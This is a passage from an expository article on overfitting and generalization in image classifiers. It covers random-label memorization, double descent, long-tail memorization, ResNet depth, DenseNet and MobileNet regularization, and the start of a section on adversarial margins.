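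The generalization gaps also need careful interpretation. Rohlfs cropped every image to 224 by 224 pixels, but EfficientNet-b7 was built for 600 by 600 images, which helps explain why it scores below the much smaller EfficientNet-b0 even on the training images. ImageNet's training images came from several search engines, while its validation images came almost entirely from Flickr. Some of the difference between training and validation accuracy may therefore come from this difference in distribution rather than from memorization.

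## Why perfect training accuracy does not show harmful overfitting

A network with 100% training accuracy has fitted every training image, including any with wrong labels. Such networks can have almost any test accuracy, and reaching 100% training accuracy often doesn't lower test accuracy. Fitting the most unusual training images can even raise it. These results contradict the traditional view that a network that fits its training data perfectly has learned too many accidental details to do well on new images.

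### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on corrupted copies of CIFAR-10. In some copies, they replaced some or all of the labels with random ones. In others, they shuffled the pixels, either in the same way for every image or differently for each. In the last, they replaced the images with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the real pixels.

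The networks fitted all of these, with training accuracy at or very near 100%. With the same training settings, random labels took only a small constant factor longer to fit than true ones. Noise images were quicker to fit than real images with random labels, perhaps because they differ more from one another than photographs do. Test accuracy declined gradually as the share of random labels rose, so the networks had learned from the correct labels while memorizing the wrong ones.

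These are some of the results on CIFAR-10. Inception is a convolutional network that runs filters of different sizes in parallel. A multilayer perceptron has no convolutions, so it treats an image as a list of numbers. Weight decay penalizes large parameters.

| Network | Labels | Parameters | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | Random | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.78% | 90.22 |
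| Multilayer perceptron, 3 hidden layers | True | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 47.61 |
| Small AlexNet | True | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 23.93 |
| Small Inception | True | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 14.25 |
| Small Inception, random crops and weight decay | True | 1.65 million | 100% | 89.05% | 10.95 |

Test accuracy ranges from chance to 89% while training accuracy stays perfect, so the gap column is just the test error.

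Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from stopping early on CIFAR-10, so reaching 100% training accuracy had done no harm there. On ImageNet, however, the test accuracy of a larger Inception network trained without augmentation, weight decay or dropout peaked at 63.16% and ended at 59.80%, with 99.53% training accuracy. With weight decay alone, test accuracy fell from 72.57% to 67.18%. These drops are far larger than chance would produce on 50,000 images. They could not have been detected from final training accuracy, which was slightly higher in the CIFAR-10 networks, where there was no such drop.

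### A small network that can fit any labels

Networks do not need to be especially large to memorize a dataset. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ different points in $d$ dimensions. The network computes

$$c(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{\langle a,z\rangle-b_j,\,0\}.$$

The proof uses a direction $a$ along which every training point $z_i$ has a different position $x_i=\langle a,z_i\rangle$. With the points sorted by position, the thresholds are placed so that $b_1<x_1<b_2<x_2<\dots<b_n<x_n$. The first point then activates only the first term of the sum, the second point activates the first two, and so on. The weight $w_1$ can therefore be set to give the first point its desired output, then $w_2$ to correct the second point without changing the first, and so on. The direction takes $d$ parameters, and the thresholds and weights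 take $n$ each.

For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with 3,072 values each, the theorem's parameter count is 103,072. The small Inception network has 16 times as many. The theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, but the random-label experiments show that ordinary training can find parameters that fit the random labels.

This is a problem for explanations of generalization that rely on limited capacity, meaning a limit on how many different labellings a type of network can produce. One common measure, Rademacher complexity, is

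$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal{H})=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of functions the network can compute and each $\sigma_i$ is a random label of +1 or −1. It measures how well the best function in the set matches random labels. If some function always matches them perfectly, the complexity is 1, its maximum, and the resulting limit on test error is so high that it rules nothing out. Another measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the network can label in every possible way, and it runs into the same difficulty.

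The small Inception network had a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the design and the images were the same. A limit on the gap that depends only on the design and the images has to allow for 90 points in both cases, so no refinement of it can help as long as it ignores the labels.

Explicit regularization, such as weight decay or data augmentation, is not the main reason image classifiers do well on test images. Removing both from the small Inception network lowered its CIFAR-10 test accuracy by 3.3 points. On ImageNet, removing both along with dropout lowered test accuracy by a much larger 18 points, but the remaining 59.80% is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

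### Double descent in larger networks

Memorizing noise does not always make test accuracy worse. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained 18-layer ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10 after giving up to 20% of the training images a random wrong label. They trained each network for 4,000 epochs, much longer than usual. As width increased, test error first fell, then rose to a peak as the networks became large enough to memorize the noise, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent.

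The peak lies at the interpolation threshold, where a network is only just able to fit the whole training set. Adding wrong labels, augmentation or more training images makes the set harder to fit and moves the peak towards larger networks. Without added label noise, the researchers found a plateau on CIFAR-10 and a peak on CIFAR-100. With adversarial training, robust test error had a prominent peak across network sizes even without added label noise. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) also varied the label noise on CIFAR-10. Its ResNet-18 experiments showed a higher peak with more noise, and some double descent even with none added.

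Nakkiran and colleagues explain the peak informally. At the threshold there is effectively only one way for the network to fit the training set, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels makes it less accurate on other images. A much larger network can fit the set in many ways, some of which fit the wrong labels without much effect on other images, and training tends to find one of these.

The reason is clearest in linear models. Suppose a model has two parameters and one training example, which requires $w_1+w_2=2$. The values (1, 1) and (101, −99) both fit perfectly, but with the second pair, small changes in the input can change the output far more. Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) changes both parameters equally and ends at (1, 1). *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (Lafon and Thomas, 2021) gives the general proof that, for linear least squares with more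 parameters than examples, gradient descent from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm (the square root of the summed squares of the parameters).

Even for linear models, though, a small norm does not fully explain low test error. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of handwritten digits, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error halved.

### Double descent during training

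A single network can also pass through the interpolation threshold as it trains. To cover this case, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure $\mathcal{T}$ as

$$\mathrm{EMC}(\mathcal{T})=\max\{n : \mathbb{E}[\text{training error of } \mathcal{T} \text{ on } n \text{ examples}]\le\varepsilon\},$$

the largest training set that the procedure can fit almost perfectly. They use $\varepsilon=0.1$ but have no principled way to choose it. Longer training raises this number, and so does a wider network. Their hypothesis is that more complexity helps when the number is well below or well above the actual size of the training set, and may hurt when the two are close.

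With 20% wrong labels, their small ResNets never fitted the training set, and test error fell throughout training. Medium-sized ones only just fitted it by the end, and their test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In large ones, test error fell, rose and fell again. With 10% wrong labels, the second fall could take the error below its first minimum, so stopping when the error first rose would have missed the best result.

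These rises and falls during training depend on noisy labels. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) averaged ten runs for each combination of width and noise level, and found a strong effect in the standard ResNet-18 only when more than about 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. This suggests that the effect does not occur below a critical noise level. Networks trained on nearly clean labels can therefore reach 100% training accuracy without a harmful phase.

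### Why early stopping and tuned regularization remove the peak

Early stopping usually prevents double descent because training ends before the network comes close to fitting the whole training set. The one exception in *Deep Double Descent* was a set of ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise. Their test error still peaked at an intermediate model size, even when each network was stopped at its best epoch.

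Regularization works differently, and linear regression shows how. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, study a model with $d$ inputs, true coefficients $\beta^*$ and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the training answers. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ discourages large coefficients. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the expected squared error on new data is

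$$\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\sigma^2 s_i^2+\tfrac{1}{d}\lambda^2\|\beta^*\|^2}{(\lambda+s_i^2)^2}\right].$$

The $s_i$ are the singular values of the training data, which measure how much the training inputs vary in each direction. Without a penalty, each direction with $s_i>0$ adds $\sigma^2/s_i^2$ to the error. When the number of examples is close to $d$, some of the $s_i$ are almost zero, and dividing the noise by them makes the error large. For example, a direction with $\sigma^2=0.25$ and $s_i=0.1$ adds 25.

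The best penalty is $\lambda=d\sigma^2/\|\beta^*\|^2$. For $d=500$ and $\|\beta^*\|=1$, this is 125, and the same direction then adds only 0.002. The paper proves that, with the best penalty, adding training examples never raises the expected error in this model, and enlarging the model never raises it in a closely related one. Its experiments show the same effect of tuned regularization in convolutional networks. However, the researchers also constructed a case with unevenly distributed noise where more examples raise the expected error even with the best penalty.

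Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% or 100% of the labels randomized. The test loss of single networks peaked near the interpolation threshold. To approximate a Bayesian prediction, they then sampled many parameter settings with a noisy form of gradient descent and averaged the resulting probabilities. The test loss of the averaged prediction had no pronounced peak.

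With fully random labels and a width of 14, the test loss was 8.66 for single networks and 2.30 for their average. The second figure is $\ln 10$, the loss from giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, which is the best possible prediction when labels are random. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from relying on one confident network out of many that would fit the data. According to the paper, the cause of double descent is still not fully understood.

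Double descent may not matter much in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, which are image classifiers not built around convolutions. They attribute this to regularization, including early stopping. They argue that researchers should use such oddities to test general theories instead of inventing a separate explanation for each. Double descent provides such a test here, because even rare cases refute the idea that a model that fits its training set perfectly must do worse than one that does not.

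### Why memorizing rare images can help

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorizing odd training images can be necessary for good test accuracy. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few subpopulations are common, but many are rare, and the rare ones together make up a substantial share of all images.

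Suppose a training set of $n$ images contains only one picture from some subpopulation. That subpopulation might make up about $1/n$ of all images, so that similar pictures appear often enough to make memorizing the label worthwhile. The picture might also be an outlier that resembles almost nothing else, and a single example is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Memorizing none of these pictures would sacrifice accuracy on the useful subpopulations, so test accuracy is higher if the classifier memorizes them all, including some outliers and wrong labels.

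Feldman calculates how much failing to fit rare examples raises the error rate under a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. A procedure that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 points above the best possible. For ten equally common classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%. The calculation assumes that the procedure cannot predict the labels of these examples from the rest of the data. When the training set contains many correctly labelled images from the same subpopulation, memorizing a wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm.

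The argument also gives the generalization gap a more exact meaning. Feldman defines the memorization of a training example as

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training with } i]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training without } i].$$

The average of the first term over the training set is training accuracy, and the average of the second is accuracy on images the network has not seen. The expected gap therefore equals the average memorization. A gap of 15 points means an average memorization of 0.15, but it does not show whether the memorized images were useful.

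### Measuring the value of memorized images

Computing memorization directly would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of ResNet-50 networks on random 70% samples of the data. For each training image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. They also used these networks to measure how much each training image affected accuracy on each test image.

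On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The memorized images were a mixture of unusual pictures, outliers and mislabelled ones, so the 3.4-point drop is the net effect of removing both useful and useless images.

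The more specific prediction is that single memorized images should help with single rare test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorized training images that raised the accuracy on some test image of the same class by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. Most of the test images in these pairs had just one such training image. Removing the influential training images from CIFAR-100 changed test accuracy as follows:

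| Test images | With all training images | Without the influential ones |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

Nearly all of the 2.5-point overall drop came from the 888 test images, as the long-tail theory predicts. The pairs were similar across ResNet, DenseNet and Inception networks of comparable accuracy.

However, some of the benefit exists only because the training and test sets overlap. Pairs with an influence above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed similar-looking objects in separate photographs.

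Memorized images are not necessarily the most valuable ones. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) ranked training images by a related measure, the estimated influence of each image on the network's prediction for that same image. Removing the lowest-scoring images, which tend to be typical examples, reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy more than removing the same number of the highest-scoring ones. This is compatible with the long-tail theory, under which rare images are worth fitting but not necessarily worth more than typical ones.

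A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that memorization may hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far theoretical results about memorization extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorization can also help models handle new combinations of rare features.

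### Whether this requires a new theory

Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers still lacked a "precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson (2025) replies in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that suitable measures had existed for decades. A preference for simple solutions, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, keeps a flexible model from harmful overfitting. This preference does not rule out complicated solutions, as a limit on capacity would.

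Wilson's example is a polynomial of high degree, $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx^j$, with a penalty $\sum_j\gamma^jw_j^2$, where $\gamma>1$, so the penalty is heavier on higher powers of $x$. If the data lie on a straight line, the model uses only the first two terms. If the data are pure noise, it uses as many terms as it needs to fit them perfectly. So a model that can memorize noise can still find a simple pattern when there is one.

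A standard result turns this into a limit on test error. Give every possible classifier $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data, with larger weights for those that have shorter descriptions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error rate $R(h)$ and the training error rate $\hat{R}(h)$ satisfy

$$R(h)\le\hat{R}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

This limit can be much lower for a classifier that fits true labels than for one that fits random labels. For $n=50{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and a classifier without training errors, a description of 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) makes $\ln(1/P(h))$ about 5,500 and the error rate at most about 24%. A description of a classifier that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes must in effect contain those labels, so $\ln(1/P(h))$ is almost certainly at least about $50{,}000\times\ln 10=115{,}000$. The limit then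 exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the classifier's 10% accuracy on new images.

For real networks, the best limits on error are informative but loose. Wilson cites a limit of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of parameters, while good networks have error rates below 5%. Other models behave like the networks in these experiments. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, fits CIFAR-10 perfectly even when some labels are wrong, and it gets gradually worse on test images as the share of wrong labels rises. Physicists and computer scientists had described double descent in simple models by 1989.

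This is a good answer to the claim that theory could not explain networks that fit noise and still generalize, but it explains less fully why training finds simple solutions. Larger networks tend to end up with solutions that compress better, and Wilson calls the reason an open question. One possible reason is that simple solutions take up a growing share of the parameter space as networks get larger. As evidence, Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until they found a network with low training loss. These networks did about as well on new data as ones trained by gradient descent, so the tendency toward simple solutions may come more from the networks themselves than from the training method.

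## What the gap looks like in ResNets, DenseNets and MobileNets

When a change to a network lowers its test accuracy, overfitting is only one possible cause. The network may instead have become harder to train, or it may be too small for the task. In both cases it underfits, so its training accuracy falls too. Stronger regularization helps a network that overfits but makes underfitting worse. The published results for ResNets, DenseNets and MobileNets include examples of all three problems, but they only partly support some of the claims made about overfitting.

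### Deeper plain networks that fit worse

He and colleagues trained convolutional networks with and without shortcuts on ImageNet. These were their validation errors:

| Layers | Plain network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Without shortcuts, the deeper network did 0.6 points worse. That is not much more than chance could produce, since each figure has a standard error of 0.2 points. The training curves are stronger evidence. The 34-layer plain network had a higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout training, which overfitting cannot explain. He et al. call this the degradation problem.

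Lack of capacity cannot explain it either. If 18 of the 34 layers copied the shallower network and the other 16 passed their input on unchanged, the deeper network would have the same training error as the shallower one. So a solution at least that good exists, but training did not find it. The researchers looked for the reason but did not find one. Batch normalization kept the signals from fading on the forward pass, the gradients had healthy sizes on the backward pass, and tripling the number of training steps did not solve the problem. The problem was worse on CIFAR-10, where a plain network of 110 layers had an error above 60%.

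Shortcuts reversed the order without adding parameters. The 34-layer ResNet had a considerably lower training error than the 18-layer one, and its validation error was 3.5 points below that of the plain 34-layer network. Someone who saw only the plain networks' validation errors might have blamed overfitting and added regularization, which would have made the fit even worse.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, describe formally why shortcuts make the shallower solution easy to reach. They write a stack of $n$ residual blocks as

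$$R(z)=(1+\lambda F_n)\circ\cdots\circ(1+\lambda F_1)(z),$$

where $F_i$ is the correction that block $i$ computes and $\lambda$ is a fixed scale, equal to 1 in an ordinary ResNet. If all the parameters of the last block are zero, its correction is zero, and the network computes exactly what $n-1$ blocks would. Every solution of the shallower network is thus also a solution of the deeper one. A plain layer with all its parameters at zero would instead erase its input.

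Training can still fail to reach these solutions. Multiplying out the stack gives $n$ terms of size $\lambda$, about $n^2/2$ terms of size $\lambda^2$, and so on, so the output can explode as blocks are added. Without batch normalization, Dherin and Munn could not train a 100-layer network at $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda=1/\sqrt{n}$, the network reached 89.0% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as with batch normalization.

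The scale also controls how well a network can fit the training data. In a 16-block network with $\lambda=0$, the blocks had no effect and the training loss stayed above 1. As Dherin and Munn raised $\lambda$ to 0.25, test accuracy rose and the network became able to fit the whole training set. Above 0.25, training diverged.

### Did the 1,202-layer ResNet overfit?

On CIFAR-10, the test error of ResNets fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56 and 6.43% with 110, but rose to 7.93% with 1,202. Poor optimization did not seem to be the cause, because the largest network had a training error below 0.1%, similar to that of the 110-layer one. He et al. attributed the worse result to overfitting and suggested that the network, with 19.4 million parameters, might be unnecessarily large for such a small dataset.

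The increase is too large to be chance. The 110-layer network's 6.43% is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61% with a standard deviation of 0.16. The average is the fairer baseline, and the 1,202-layer network's test error is 1.3 points above it. The gap between training and test accuracy is about 7.8 points for the 1,202-layer network and about 6.5 for the 110-layer network. Because both networks fit the training set almost perfectly, these gaps are nearly the same as the test errors and do not show whether the number of layers, the number of parameters or the training procedure caused the difference.

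Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, trained both networks again, with and without a new form of regularization. For each batch of training images, stochastic depth switches off a random selection of blocks, leaving only their shortcuts. Block $\ell$ of $L$ stays on with probability

$$p_\ell = 1-\frac{\ell}{L}(1-p_L),$$

and the researchers set $p_L=0.5$. The first blocks are therefore almost always on, and the last one is on half the time. On average, about 40 of the 54 blocks in the 110-layer network are active during training, and about 450 of the 600 in the 1,202-layer one. At test time all blocks are on, with each correction multiplied by its $p_\ell$.

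| CIFAR-10 test error | 110 layers | 1,202 layers |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 6.43% (mean 6.61%) | 7.93% |
| Rerun at constant depth | 6.41% | 6.67% |
| Rerun with stochastic depth | 5.25% | 4.91% |

In the constant-depth rerun, most of the penalty for extra depth disappeared. The remaining difference of 0.26 points is 26 test images, which could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues trained for longer than He and colleagues, and took the test error at the epoch with the lowest validation error. That choice of epoch would hide any overfitting late in training, so the original network may still have overfitted. But the rerun shows that the penalty depended on how the network was trained and when its error was measured.

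Stochastic depth then lowered the test error of the 1,202-layer network by 1.76 points, far more than chance would produce, without removing any parameters. This fits the overfitting diagnosis, because regularization should help a network that overfits. But stochastic depth also strengthens the gradients that reach the early layers, and Huang and colleagues credit both effects. The original network's near-zero training error makes it unlikely that optimization simply failed, but better gradients could still have led to a solution that generalizes better than others that fit the training data.

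Their other experiments also suggest that the benefit of stochastic depth depends on the task. On ImageNet, it did not help a 152-layer ResNet, whose validation error after 120 epochs was 21.98% with it and 21.78% without. ImageNet has 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so a network of that size is less likely to overfit. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, a 152-layer ResNet trained at constant depth showed harmful overfitting. Its test error began to rise after the first learning-rate cut and kept rising until the end of training.

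Other large ResNets did well on CIFAR-10 without stochastic depth. The DenseNet paper by Huang and colleagues lists an error of 4.17% for a wide 28-layer ResNet with 36.5 million parameters. It also lists errors of 4.62% for a 1,001-layer ResNet that applies batch normalization before each convolution instead of after it, and 5.46% for a 164-layer version. So the 1,202-layer network probably did overfit the way He and colleagues trained it, but neither its depth nor its size made overfitting unavoidable.

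Extra layers don't always keep widening the gap either. *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (2026) reports the gap in loss for ResNets of increasing depth on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both the gap and the test accuracy levelled off, and the curves for 12 and 24 layers largely overlapped.

In Dherin and Munn's experiments with batch normalization, test accuracy fell from 90.0% with 10 layers to 89.0% with 100, a drop several times the variation they report between runs. They give only test accuracies for these networks, and without training accuracy we can't tell whether the drop comes from overfitting or poor optimization.

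### Whether DenseNets overfit less

The DenseNet paper attributes DenseNets' lower tendency to overfit to their more efficient use of parameters. Its main evidence is that DenseNets improved most on earlier results when trained without augmentation, and therefore on fewer distinct images. On CIFAR-10, the best DenseNet reduced the lowest previous error from 7.33% to 5.19% without augmentation and from 4.17% to 3.46% with it, relative reductions of 29% and 17%.

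The table compares some of the paper's CIFAR-10 test errors for DenseNets with those for a ResNet. The compact DenseNet reduces the number of channels entering each 3-by-3 convolution and halves the number passed from one block to the next. The growth rate is the number of channels each layer adds.

| Network | Parameters | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 1,001 layers | 10.2 million | 4.62% | 10.56% |
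| Compact DenseNet, 100 layers, growth rate 12 | 0.8 million | 4.51% | 5.92% |
| DenseNet, 100 layers, growth rate 12 | 7.0 million | 4.10% | 5.77% |
| DenseNet, 100 layers, growth rate 24 | 27.2 million | 3.74% | 5.83% |

Removing augmentation lowered the ResNet's test accuracy by 5.9 points and the compact DenseNet's by only 1.4. The DenseNets trained without augmentation used dropout instead, and the paper mentions none for the ResNet, so dropout may account for some of the DenseNet's advantage. Size is a poor explanation for the difference, since the DenseNet with 27.2 million parameters lost only 2.1 points.

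Huang and colleagues found possible overfitting in a single case. Doubling the growth rate from 12 to 24 roughly quadrupled the number of parameters, and without augmentation the CIFAR-10 error rose from 5.77% to 5.83%. That is a difference of 6 images in 10,000 between two single runs, which could easily be chance. The same change lowered the error on CIFAR-100 without augmentation, from 23.79% to 23.42%, so this case is very weak evidence that large DenseNets overfit. A later version of the paper, *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), repeats the claim about overfitting but covers only the compact design, so it doesn't include this case.

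With augmentation, the 1,001-layer ResNet reached a lower training loss than the compact DenseNet, but their test errors differed by only 0.11 points. The ResNet's closer fit to its training images brought no benefit on new ones, so its gap in loss was probably larger. This is not evidence of harmful overfitting, because the closer fit didn't make its test error noticeably worse.

DenseNets show little sign of an advantage on ImageNet. Rohlfs measured a gap of 12.6 points for both the 201-layer DenseNet and the 101-layer ResNet, although the ResNet has more than twice as many parameters. Huang and colleagues made their claim mainly about smaller training sets, where the evidence is better but doesn't include training accuracies.

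### Why small MobileNets get less regularization

Howard and colleagues used less regularization and augmentation for MobileNets than was common for large networks, reasoning that small models have less trouble with overfitting. They left out label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct label a probability somewhat below 100%. They also limited how small the random crops of training images could be, since very small crops are harder to classify.

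Howard and colleagues found it important to put little or no weight decay on a MobileNet's depthwise filters. Each of these filters processes a single channel, and together they hold only about 1% of the network's parameters.

A setting called the width multiplier makes a MobileNet smaller by reducing the number of channels in every layer. Halving the channels leaves about a quarter of the parameters in most layers, because each pointwise filter connects every input channel to every output channel. All four networks below had the same training settings:

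| Width multiplier | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.2 million | 70.6% |
| 0.75 | 2.6 million | 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 million | 63.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 million | 50.6% |

The 20-point fall looks like underfitting, but Howard and colleagues published no training accuracies to confirm it. The closest available evidence is Rohlfs's measurements of a later design, MobileNet v3. The small version's training accuracy was 13.2 points lower than the large version's, and its validation accuracy was 6.4 points lower, so its gap was 12.0 points compared with 18.8. The narrower gap reflects a worse fit, and choosing the small version for its gap would mean choosing the less accurate network.

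The large version also had the widest gap of the twelve ImageNet networks that Rohlfs tested, which included much bigger ResNets. The advice to regularize less therefore does not apply to every MobileNet.

### Testing for underfitting

Without training accuracies, researchers can still look for underfitting by changing the amount of regularization. In *Network Augmentation for Tiny Deep Learning*, Cai, Gan and colleagues (2021) applied Mixup, AutoAugment and DropBlock to both ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2-Tiny, which has 34 times fewer parameters and needs 174 times less computation. Mixup blends pairs of training images, AutoAugment applies combinations of image changes chosen by an automated search, and DropBlock is a form of dropout that removes neighbouring values together.

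| ImageNet accuracy | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.8% | 52.4% |
| Mixup | 77.9% | 51.7% |
| AutoAugment | 77.6% | 51.0% |
| DropBlock | 78.4% | 48.7% |
| Network augmentation | 76.5% | 53.7% |

All three regularizers helped the large network and hurt the tiny one. The last row shows the reverse treatment, which gives the network extra capacity during training. The tiny network, with parameters $W_t$, becomes part of a wider network with additional parameters $W_i$, and training minimizes

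$$L(W_t)+\alpha L([W_t,W_i]).$$

The first term trains the tiny network to classify images by itself, and the second trains it to work as part of the wider one. The researchers set $\alpha=1$, used one of several wider networks at each step, and discarded the extra parameters after training.

Network augmentation helped narrower networks more, adding 1.5 points to MobileNetV2 at a width multiplier of 0.35 and 0.9 points at 1.0. Longer training also helped. The baseline accuracy of MobileNetV2-Tiny rose from 51.7% after 150 epochs to 53.1% after 600. *NetBooster* (2023) also attributes the limits of tiny networks to underfitting and expands them during training.

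A regularizer can also hurt because it is set too high. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives an example in which an unregularized network fits all 80 of its training photographs. With a weight decay of 0.01, training accuracy no longer reaches 100% and validation accuracy drops too, while dropout and augmentation each bring a modest improvement. One bad result from one regularizer is therefore weak evidence of underfitting. The evidence that MobileNetV2-Tiny underfits is stronger, because three different regularizers lowered its accuracy and extra capacity raised it.

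### Recent training methods and the gap

A useful regularizer often lowers training accuracy and raises test accuracy, but recent papers do not always report both. *PENEX* (2025) compares five loss functions for training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Test accuracies ranged only from 94.5% to 94.9%, each with an uncertainty of 0.2 points. The paper does not report training accuracies, so we can't tell whether the losses led to different fits.

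Test loss could not substitute for accuracy because the two ranked the networks differently. Label smoothing had the highest average accuracy (94.9%) but also the highest test cross-entropy (0.259). Ordinary cross-entropy training had an accuracy of 94.7% and a test cross-entropy of 0.197.

Recent work also shows that a network with a smaller gap can have lower test accuracy. *GradAttn* (Ghoshal and Buckchash, 2026) replaces the shortcuts in a ResNet-18 with an attention mechanism that learns how to weight features from different depths. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-18 had a gap of 6.52 points, but its test accuracy of 92.10% was higher than that of a variant with a gap of 3.16 points. The experiments used a single random seed, so they are weak evidence about which design is better in general.

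Regularization can cause this pattern. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, in a different family of networks, weight decay narrowed the gap but lowered test accuracy on three image datasets.

*Cross-regularization* (2025) describes a method that adjusts regularization during training, using validation data to decide how much random noise to add inside a network. In a wide 16-layer ResNet, the gap opened at about epoch 5, when validation performance stopped improving, and the noise increased. The noise increased again around epoch 40, as training accuracy approached 100%.

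### Diagnosing three models from their learning curves

Suppose a team trains three CIFAR-10 models that all finish with 88% validation accuracy, although an older network reached 92%. Model A is an 80-layer plain network, model B is a narrow MobileNet, and model C is a wide ResNet trained without augmentation. The team measures training accuracy on unaltered images, because augmentation would make the logged figures too low. These invented learning curves show training accuracy followed by validation accuracy:

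| Epoch | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% / 83% | 84% / 83% | 95% / 90% |
| 100 | 88% / 86% | 88% / 86% | 99% / 91% |
| 200 | 90% / 88% | 90% / 88% | 100% / 88% |

Model C has harmful overfitting. Between epochs 100 and 200 its training accuracy rose by 1 point and its validation accuracy fell by 3, which is well beyond chance if the validation set has several thousand images. Models A and B both underfit, and their curves are identical, so the curves cannot show why. That takes another training run for each:

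| Change | Training / validation accuracy after the change |
|---|---|
| Model A with 20 layers instead of 80 | 96% / 91% |
| Model B with twice as many channels | 97% / 92% |
| Model C with random crops and flips | 98% / 93% |

Model A fits better with fewer layers, so it has an optimization problem like that of the 34-layer plain network. The team should add shortcuts or use fewer layers.

Model B fits better with more channels, so it is too small. If it has to stay small enough for a phone, the team can try weaker regularization, longer training or network augmentation.

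For model C, stopping at epoch 100 would recover the lost 3 points, even though the gap at that epoch is 8 points, four times that of the other two models. Augmentation does better, lowering the final training accuracy by 2 points and raising validation accuracy by 5. If many of the training labels were wrong, the team should also try training longer before settling on an early stop, because validation accuracy might recover in a second descent.

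## Why an accurate classifier can still be fooled by small perturbations

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions with different labels, and the borders between these regions are its decision boundary. Accuracy is the share of images that fall on the correct side of the boundary, regardless of how far from it they are. An image whose label would flip if every pixel changed by 1/255 counts the same as one that would keep its label through a change of 50/255.

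*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes two measures of robustness that test accuracy doesn't capture. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still gets right under every perturbation up to a chosen size, called the budget. The average margin, which doesn't depend on a budget, is the average distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. The two are connected because a correctly classified image withstands every change smaller than its margin. Suppose two classifiers both get 95% of the test images right, but the margins are all 20/255 for one and 2/255 for the other. With a budget of 8/255, the first has a robust accuracy of 95% and the second 0%.

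### The margin of a linear classifier

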